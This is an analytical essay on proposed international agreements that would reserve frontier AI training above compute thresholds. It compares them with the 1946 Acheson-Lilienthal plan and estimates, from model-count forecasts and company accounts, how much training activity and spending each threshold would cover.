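# What states and companies would give up under an internationally reserved tier of frontier AI

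## The reserved tier and the 1946 plan behind it

A reserved tier is the set of AI activities that an international agreement would forbid to states and companies, or leave to an international body alone. Work outside the tier stays open to all, sometimes under supervision. Most proposals draw the line at an amount of computing, above which nobody, or only the international body, may train a model. Governments and companies that signed such an agreement would have to stop some work they do now and give up some they hope to do. How much they would lose depends on where the line is set, and the thresholds in current proposals differ by up to a factor of ten thousand.

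No international agreement reserves a tier of frontier AI. The design goes back to the first American plan for controlling nuclear energy, published in 1946, which raised the same problem of what participants would have to give up and included a rough estimate of it.

### The division of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary. Most of the work was done by five consultants, including David Lilienthal, who chaired them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The State Department published it as a basis for discussion, not as policy, and no government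 ever put it into effect.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that inspectors could not police a mere promise to use atomic energy peacefully. If nations were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to work out what the uranium was for. Giving the Authority the sole right to mine would remove that problem, because any other mine would be a violation. Under this rule, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal," a point the report makes several times.

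That approach needs a list of forbidden operations. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and turning these into a weapon. The Authority alone would therefore

- prospect for, mine and refine uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235;
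- run the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- do research on atomic explosives.

Nations and private firms would keep the rest. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science without limit. Under licence, they could run small reactors for research and making isotopes. They could also run power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, though the consultants called this case "more marginal". These would burn denatured fuel, which is uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs but still usable for power. The Authority would own the fuel and lease it out.

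Reserving everything would have been simpler to police, but the consultants rejected it. They wrote that a total monopoly would change many American industrial practices for the worse, would be "hard to live under", and might in time lose the public support on which security depended. It might even make agreement impossible. When they discussed the Authority's charter, they again urged its drafters to keep the open field as wide as possible, in case "the price of security" came to look too high. This is the earliest clear statement of the idea that the size of the reserved tier decides whether anyone accepts it. The five consultants were well informed, and one was a vice-president of the Monsanto Chemical Company, but they offered no evidence for this judgement beyond their experience.

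### Where "about half" comes from

The 1946 plan estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of any large atomic power industry would be reserved as an international monopoly.

The ratio follows from the way reactors make plutonium. A production reactor splits atoms of uranium-235, and each split releases energy and spare neutrons. When an atom of the more common uranium-238 absorbs one of those neutrons, it turns into plutonium after a few days. Very roughly, one atom of plutonium appears for each atom split. Splitting that plutonium atom in a licensed reactor releases about as much energy as the first split, so the Authority's plant and the licensed plant each produce one unit. Wartime figures in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the bomb project, agree with this. They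 put the plant needed to make a kilogram of plutonium a day at 500,000 to 1,500,000 kilowatts. Splitting a kilogram releases about 21 million kilowatt-hours of heat, which over a day is close to 900,000 kilowatts, near the middle of that range.

The half matters less than it may seem. It was a share of an industry that did not exist yet, because the plutonium reactors of 1946 ran too cool to generate electricity. It was also a share of ownership, and the public would still have received the power. The Authority would hand over its plants' output to the host country at the bus bar, where electricity leaves a power station, and the country would decide how to distribute and use it. The host would give up control of the plants, which the Authority would spread among countries to keep a strategic balance, treating a nation's need for power as secondary.

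The open half also depended on denaturing, which was less reliable than the first readers supposed. In April 1946 the Department of State (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct the public's impression. Removing the denaturant would require a large separation plant. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, though a country that already had such a plant might need only months. The scientists concluded that denaturing was helpful but could not make a system safe by itself. If denaturing had failed, the power reactors would have moved to the reserved side, and the monopoly's share would have risen from a half towards the whole.

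The burden would also have fallen unevenly. The United States would have handed over its working plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, a weapons laboratory and its stockpile. The consultants accepted that nearly all of the American advantage would disappear. This is activity lost, meaning work that a state or company does now and would have to stop. Most other countries had nothing to close, but they would have given up the freedom to build such plants later. This is option lost, meaning work that a state or company does not do but wants to remain free to start. Budgets and accounts record activity lost but not option lost, though a government can care a great deal about an option on which it has spent nothing.

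### What an AI line measures

The 1946 plan still has supporters. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, and one of them, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, explicitly revives the idea of international control. Critics of the analogy object that AI is digital and hard to detect, that companies do much of the development, and that it has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that we can also learn from the differences between the two technologies. The objection about AI's many uses seems the most serious when considering what states and companies would give up. The consultants of 1946 were dividing up an industry that did not yet exist, whereas a line between reserved and permitted AI would divide products already on sale, and the models that earn the money are often the ones that worry the treaty's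 drafters.

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a huge body of general data, then use post-training to shape the model for conversation, reasoning or a particular job. Running the trained model to serve users is called inference.

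Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the number of operations in a training run, which stands in for how capable the model may be, from operations per second, which measure the speed of the machine. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, they would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks.) Each chip would perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a thousand chips would finish the same run in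 under twelve days, and a hundred thousand would take nearly four months to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Drafters like compute as a measure because a government can check it without judging anybody's intentions, which is also why the consultants liked uranium mines. Developers can estimate a run's compute before they start, and inspectors can verify it from the chips. Limiting capability would be better, as MIRI concedes, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists. Compute tracks capability only loosely, since a smaller run with better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model.

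A compute limit also has to define which computing counts. Before the final training run, which produces a released model, developers test designs on smaller models, generate data and train models they never release. Research compute includes all of this and the final run. A limit on single runs may not cover much of this computing. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre counts data preparation and fine-tuning towards a model's total. If a small model learned from a larger one's output, he also counts the larger one's training. He excludes trial models that people examined and discarded. Under that rule, a company could train and discard a hundred trial models at 10²⁶ FLOP each, using ten times his limit in total, without violating it.

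### The lines on offer

The strictest of the outright bans comes from MIRI's own staff. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, with enforcement by a coalition led by the United States and China. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The agreement would also restrict some AI research. The threshold is this low because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and they want a wide margin. *Article IV*, a draft treaty text with the same thresholds, would let two-thirds of an executive council authorise runs above the limit for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Under the same text, a reported run would count as approved if the treaty's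 agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period.

Aguirre sets his limit a thousand times higher. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computing behind a model's output and another of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which an AI system runs. Reporting would start at 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the limits and could raise or lower them. Al Ramiah and colleagues focus more on how to enforce a pause than on where it should begin, and they mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling.

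The other family of proposals keeps the 1946 idea of an operator. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would make one international institution the only body allowed to train models above a compute threshold (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability in all areas). *Taking control* (2023) would give the same consortium an exclusive mandate for critical frontier research and impose a global cap on everyone else. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such schemes, Miotti and Wasil would reserve everything above 10²⁴ FLOP for MAGIC, while Bilge would reserve everything above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and cap the laboratory itself at 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. The review also describes a proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues that uses levels of risk instead of compute.

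MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs around a million dollars. The cost column below scales that figure with compute, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It covers a single run and excludes the cost of research.

| Proposal | Line | Cost of one run at the line | Who may work above it | Models trained before the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² | $1 million | Nobody, apart from voted exceptions | Stay in use |
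| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | $10 million | Nobody while the pause lasts | Pause aims at new training runs |
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 10²⁷ FLOP; reporting from 10²⁵ | $1 billion | Nobody until states agree to lift the cap | Out of use if above the cap |
| MAGIC (Miotti and Wasil) | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1 million | The international consortium | Moratorium applies to training runs |
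| Joint AI Safety Laboratory (Bilge) | 10²³ FLOP; full ban from 2.5×10²⁵ | $100,000; $25 million | The international laboratory, up to the full ban | Lines apply to development |

The last column matters as much as the second. MIRI would let people keep using any model made before the agreement, including those far above 10²⁴ FLOP, and apply up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training to it. Under this existing-model exemption, a company would keep its current products and the income from them but lose their successors. Aguirre's cap applies to deployment as well as training, so a model above 10²⁷ FLOP would have to be withdrawn. MIRI allows the exemption because it judged the frontier models of the time not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Scher and colleagues say that if somebody has already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm in use, an agreement has to control inference as well.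 The exemption gets harder to defend the longer negotiations take, because somebody might train such a model in the meantime.

What the public loses also depends on whether an international body works above the line. A consortium could share what it builds, much as the Authority would have passed on its electricity, and *Taking control* gives MAGIC the job of spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world. A closed tier produces nothing while it lasts, which Scher and colleagues expect could be decades. The first of the three phases in *A Narrow Path* consists of measures meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. The one-half estimate of 1946 is therefore a fair guide to what the public would lose under a body like MAGIC, but a poor guide to what it would lose under a ban.

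Some planners want no fixed line. In July 2026 the forecasters of the AI Futures Project published one such recommendation, *AI 2040*. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, existing companies would keep training and selling models in data centres that the United States and China both audit, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. Only superintelligence would be delayed, until about 2040. One of the forecasters' reasons is that an agreement that froze everything for fifty years would probably collapse, which is close to the consultants' worry about restrictions that chafe.

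A fixed compute threshold would also go out of date. The consultants warned that new knowledge would shift the boundary between safe and dangerous, and it did. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be too plentiful for anyone to control every mine. The boundary shifts faster in AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years' time would match one of 9×10²⁴ today, so an unchanged threshold would permit increasingly capable models. To hold capability steady, an agency would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and runs that were legal when states signed would become illegal.

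### Four costs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would have downsides: beneficial AI that nobody would build, the loss of the American lead, secrets that might leak through inspections, and harm to industry and financial markets. They don't estimate the size of these losses. Doing so requires separating four things that people tend to conflate.

Present spending is the money that now goes into work above the line. Company accounts could in principle show this lost activity, but companies do not sort their spending by the size of a training run. Not all of the spending is a loss, because a company that may not start a run keeps the money it would have spent on it. It cannot recover the money already spent on chips and buildings, though these keep some value if the agreement lets companies use them to run existing models, as the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues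 would in monitored facilities.

Expected future profit is what owners hope to earn from models that do not exist yet. It may be far larger than present spending, but it is much less certain. Companies spend on training because they expect this profit, so adding the two together counts part of the loss twice.

When a discovery comes late or never, everyone who would have used it loses out, as well as the company that paid for the research. The size of this loss depends a good deal on whether the reserved tier covers only final training runs or also the experiments before them, and on how freely the council grants exceptions.

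The loss of national options is the hardest to value. A government whose companies and laboratories train nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP would give up no current activity under Scher and colleagues' limit, but it would lose the right to catch up. The exemption for existing models eases the agreement's burden on countries whose companies already have large models. It makes the loss worse for every other country, because the leaders would keep their models and no one else could train their own.

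## How many models and how much training compute lie above each line

The leading AI companies mostly don't publish their training figures, so outsiders have to estimate what lies above each line. The main public source is a database kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the database covered more than 3,700 models by late November 2026. Forecasters mostly use a smaller set that Epoch AI calls notable. A model is notable if it advanced the state of the art, gained over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to train, or mattered historically.

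Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used the notable models to forecast how many would exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They had regulation in mind. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set controls on models above 10²⁶. But because their forecast assumes that nobody stops developers from building these models, it can also be used to estimate what a ban would prevent.

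### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because the database still lacked many of that year's models. The forecast has four steps:

1. Project all the compute used for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a forecast written for the *AI 2027* scenario expected total AI compute to grow 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1-fold.
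2. Split off the compute that trains released models. They put this at 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the following two years. Inference, experiments and everything else take the remainder.
3. Set the size of the year's largest run, at between 5% and 50% of that training compute. GPT-3 took about 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022.
4. Spread the training compute over models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017–2023. Then draw models from each size band until the band's compute runs out, and count those above each threshold.

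They repeated this 1,000 times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives their median for the total number of models released by each date, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Line | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

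If an agreement exempted models already released, the increase in models above the line would matter more than the total. For an agreement that took effect at the start of 2027, subtracting the medians suggests that developers would forgo roughly 88 models over the next two years with a line at 10²⁵ FLOP, 57 at 10²⁶ and 25 at 10²⁷. For the stricter line of 10²⁴, which MIRI's staff and MAGIC's designers favour, Kumar and Manning give only past counts. The database had 3 models above that line by the end of 2021, 8 a year later and 19 by the end of 2023.

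The forecast is most sensitive to the largest run's share of training compute, which we can estimate from only a handful of past years. In Kumar and Manning's worked example, the largest run's size band has room for about 5 models if that run takes half of all training compute, and 56 if it takes a twentieth. The forecast also depends on how compute is split between training and other uses. Epoch AI's economic model puts training at 70–90% of compute, and using that range raises the median forecast for 2028 from 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP to 221.

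Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020–2023, and the true counts all fell inside the 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, which seems too generous because they had used those same years to fit it and some of the intervals are very wide. For example, the interval for models above 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2023 was 36 to 128, and the actual number was 54.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a second forecast. It estimates the compute of the largest training run from hardware investment, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run, then projects how many notable models will appear each year and how much less compute they will use than the largest. Its median scenario has around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. These figures fall to about 10 and 61 if investment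 stalls, and rise to about 80 and 528 if it booms and spreads across many developers. The figure of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for almost the same date, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

### Most of the compute goes to a few models

The share of training compute above a line is a better estimate of how much activity the line reserves than the number of models above it. A model count gives a run just over the line the same weight as one fifty times larger.

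In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning put the training compute of all the year's notable models at 1.35×10²⁶ FLOP, of which 1.22×10²⁶, or 90%, went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra. The next band down, from 5×10²³ to 5×10²⁴, received 8.6%. The three bands below that received about 1.0%, 0.11% and 0.011%. (These last three come from the paper's FLOP figures, because the percentages printed beside them are a hundred times too small.)

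Other years look similar, and Kumar and Manning summarise the pattern in one formula. Let M be the largest training run of the year and m any smaller size. The share of training compute that goes to models of size m or below is then about

(m/M)ᵏ

where k measures how strongly compute concentrates in large models. In the data for 2017–2023, k lies between roughly 0.9 and 1.1. With k = 1, all the models up to a tenth of the largest one's size together use a tenth of the compute, which leaves 90% for the models above them.

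The formula can be checked against individual models. Four notable models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates 2.1×10²⁵ for GPT-4, 2.2×10²⁵ for GPT-4 Turbo, 5.0×10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra and 1.0×10²⁵ for Inflection-2. Together they account for 76% of Kumar and Manning's total for the year, compared with the 80% the formula predicts. A line at 10²⁵ would therefore have reserved about three-quarters of the year's compute but only four of the 44 notable models of 2023 whose compute was known.

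According to Epoch AI, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run as of September 2026, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. With k = 1, the share below 10²⁵ FLOP is 10²⁵ divided by 5×10²⁶, or 2%, so 98% lies above. The second column of the table gives the same calculation for the other lines.

| Line | Share above, M = 5×10²⁶, k = 1 | Share above, M = 5×10²⁶, k = 0.5 | Share above, M = 5×10²⁷, k = 1 |
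|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 99.8% | 96% | 99.98% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 98% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 80% | 55% | 98% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The column for k = 0.5 allows for small models that the database misses, which is why Kumar and Manning also tried values this low. The last column is hypothetical. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If someone had kept to that trend after Grok 4, the largest training run of December 2026 would be around 5×10²⁷ FLOP.

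Raising the line a hundredfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, would free only about a fifth of the training compute in the second column. Companies at the frontier would lose nearly all their large-scale training of new models either way. The choice matters much more to developers whose largest models fall between the two lines. With a line at 10²⁷, developers would give up only the option of crossing it, because there is no known activity above it. That could change within a year or two (see the last column).

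The number of models above 10²⁷ FLOP may already have changed. Epoch AI classes its estimate for Grok 4 as speculative, which allows for an error of about thirtyfold in either direction, and says the estimate relies largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. The true figure seems unlikely to be that far below the estimate, because the estimate for the earlier Grok-3, 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP, rests on better evidence. There is less evidence on how far above the estimate it could be. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, which at full speed would complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days. Real training runs use only part of a chip's capacity, so a run of that size would take weeks.

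These percentages are also shares of only the compute that trains released models, which Kumar and Manning assume is 40% of all AI compute. On that assumption, a line at 10²⁵ would reserve about 39% of all AI compute. If the share is instead 70%, as in Epoch AI's economic model for 2026, the line would reserve 69%. An agreement that also restricted experiments would reserve more.

### What the 2026 data can confirm

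By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that about two models above the threshold appeared each month during 2024. At that pace the total would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, the same as Kumar and Manning's median, and would reach about 69 by the end of 2026, compared with their 77. Both sets of figures are extrapolations, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

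A count for 2026 is harder because compute figures are missing for the models that matter most. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table of model scores has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.8×10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, two Chinese open-weight models released that year. Both are below 10²⁵, so a naive count of 2026 models with compute estimates would suggest that hardly anyone was still crossing that line.

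The gap has a technical cause as well as a commercial one. Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute if the developer discloses either the model's size and the amount of training data, or the chips and the training time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, quantity of data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without such disclosures, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores by fitting a curve to models for which both are known. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6×10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0×10²⁴. The method also doesn't work for reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering and so score higher than their training compute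 would suggest. Eight of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list have no compute figure, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

Epoch AI estimates that at least three models were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. All three came out in the first seven months of 2025. Kumar and Manning had expected between 3 and 11 by the end of that year, and Epoch AI about 10 by 2026, so the known number is at the bottom of the range or below it. Undisclosed models may make up the difference, or companies may have trained fewer very large models than the trend implied. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, less than a seventh of Grok 4's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find better training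 methods before committing to long runs. If so, the number of released models above a line has become a worse guide to how much work goes on above it.

Recent release counts also suggest that the forecasts may be too high. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of notable models with known compute grows by 18% a year. Stanford HAI, using the same database in February 2026, counted 119 notable models of all kinds released in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. However, late additions will probably raise the 2025 figure, and a fall in the number of small models would barely change the number above 10²⁶. I would give the most weight to the lower halves of the published intervals, but this is a judgement because so much is undisclosed.

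Other errors make the estimates too low. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025 but classed only 156 as notable, so forecasts based on notable models miss at least half of the models above that line. They miss a smaller share near the frontier. Versions made by further training an existing model also don't count separately. DeepSeek-R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3, so the two count as one model, though an agreement could count them differently. Models that a company never reveals are also missing. In 2025 Epoch AI thought it likely that the largest models would generally be publicly known. If companies keep their largest models for internal use, the value of M in the calculation above is too low, and so is the estimated share above every line.

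### How a fixed line ages

The number of new models above a fixed FLOP line rises each year, and Kumar and Manning's formula helps explain how fast. With k = 1, each tenfold band of model sizes gets ten times as much compute as the band below it. Its models are also ten times larger, so the two bands contain about the same number of models. The forecast is for roughly 15 new models a year in the top band, so about 15 a year exceed a line ten times below the largest run, and about 30 exceed a line a hundred times below it. If the largest run grows four- or fivefold a year, it moves six or seven tenths of a band further from a fixed line each year, which raises the annual count by about ten models. Kumar and Manning's medians for 10²⁵ FLOP rise at roughly this rate, from 22 new models in 2025 to 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years.

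The burden of a fixed line would grow as training runs get larger. In 2023, a line at 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped no training runs. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the same line would reserve about 80% of training compute, and with a run ten times larger, it would reserve 98%.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving line that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It covers a median of 14–16 models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. The number stays level because growth in total compute raises the line along with the models' training compute. Such a line might suit a rule under which developers report their largest projects. But if training above the line were prohibited, the largest run would stop growing and the line would become fixed, unless an international body trained larger models and its runs counted.

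Meanwhile, models below the line keep improving. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 126 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scored about 150 with less than half the compute. A line at 10²⁵ would have forbidden GPT-4 and permitted a far stronger model three years later. DeepSeek's model also matched GPT-5, which used about seven times as much compute, and scored slightly above Grok 4, which used about fifty times as much. The best score in the mid-2026 table was 161, for GPT-5.5 Pro. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so DeepSeek's model was less than a year behind.

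Better training algorithms probably explain much of this gain, but not all. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a reasoning model tested at its maximum setting, so some of the gain comes from computation when the model is run, which a limit on training compute doesn't restrict. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one. After a ban, how much they could do this would depend on which larger models were still available. The compute estimate is also uncertain, because Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives a tenfold error either way for estimates in its class, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro may lie above 10²⁵.

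The two kinds of ageing call for opposite corrections. An agency that wanted to limit the burden on industry would raise the line as more models crossed it, which is one of the options Epoch AI gives regulators, while one that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would have to keep lowering it. A government deciding whether to sign therefore has to consider where the line starts, who may move it, and in which direction.

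The EU has already found it awkward to change even a mild threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

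## What company accounts show about spending above the lines

Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of all AI compute goes into training released models. The share appears much smaller in the few company accounts that have become public. At OpenAI, training released models took about 7% of compute spending in 2024, and most of the rest went to research. The commercial cost of an agreement therefore depends heavily on whether it reserves only final training runs or also the research before them.

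### Final runs and the research before them

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish detailed finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu took each company's research compute spending from listing documents or press reports, and estimated the cost of its final runs mostly from the training compute in Epoch AI's database. They matched each year of spending to the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for compute months before a model comes out.

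The OpenAI figure rests on the weakest documents. Epoch AI started from press reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute "amortized over multiple years", meaning spread over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which put the full cost of research compute at $2 billion. Training and research together then come to $5 billion, and inference brings the total to nearly $7 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, training and research would come to $6 billion. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

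Most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the model used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. Epoch AI put the final runs of all OpenAI's models at roughly $500 million, but that figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Even at $1 billion, final runs would have been only 15% of OpenAI's compute bill.

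The table applies these figures to three possible agreements, using a rounded total of $7 billion.

| What the agreement reserves | OpenAI's affected compute spending, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| All research compute | $5 billion | 71% |
| All research compute, and inference on existing models | $7 billion | 100% |

The first row would be nearly the same with a line at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, because most of the spending is on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, which are probably both above 10²⁵ FLOP. The affected spending is ten times larger in the second row than in the first.

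Most of the proposed agreements would fall somewhere between those two rows. A limit on single runs would also apply to any experiment large enough to cross it, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the experiments are. Companies would also have less reason to run some experiments below the limit, because those experiments test methods for huge runs that would no longer be allowed. The results could still help a company build better small models, so it might redirect part of the $4.5 billion instead of saving it.

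The figures for the two Chinese companies fit the general pattern but don't establish an exact ratio. MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers compute from outside suppliers but not the company's own machines. All three ratios also measure spending, and final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is higher than their share of spending. If final runs used chips twice as efficiently as everything else, OpenAI's 7% of spending would become about 13% of operations, still far below 40%.

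Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which methods work. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. If followers do learn this way, they can avoid part of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on finding out what works. A country or company that joined an agreement late in the race would then be giving up an option that costs less than the leaders' budgets suggest.

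### Anthropic's prospectus and other recent accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best documented of the large developers because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before that, outsiders relied on press reports, from which Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion (42%) for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for staff and other costs. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at the three companies above, they cost Anthropic between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion.

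The prospectus suggests that Epoch AI's total for costs was too low. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025, while Epoch AI had used a loss of $5.2 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Epoch AI's excludes depreciation. But if revenue was near the reported $4.5 billion, total costs were above $12.5 billion, and research compute was closer to a third of that total.

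The estimate for compute is better supported. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for the whole year would require $2.4 billion in the final quarter, which is consistent with the rapid growth before and after.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | All expenses | Basis |
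|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Unknown | Press reports of investor documents, partly projected |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | $34 billion | Press reports for compute; leaked audited accounts for the total |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $9.7 billion, probably too low | Press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Over $4.4 billion | Under $3 billion | $17 billion | Prospectus, unaudited |
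| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $314 million | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $312 million | Listing documents |

The *Financial Times* verified a leak of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. That agrees with press reports of about $16 billion for cloud compute, although the payments to Microsoft may cover other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so the research share had fallen from 71% as the number of users grew.

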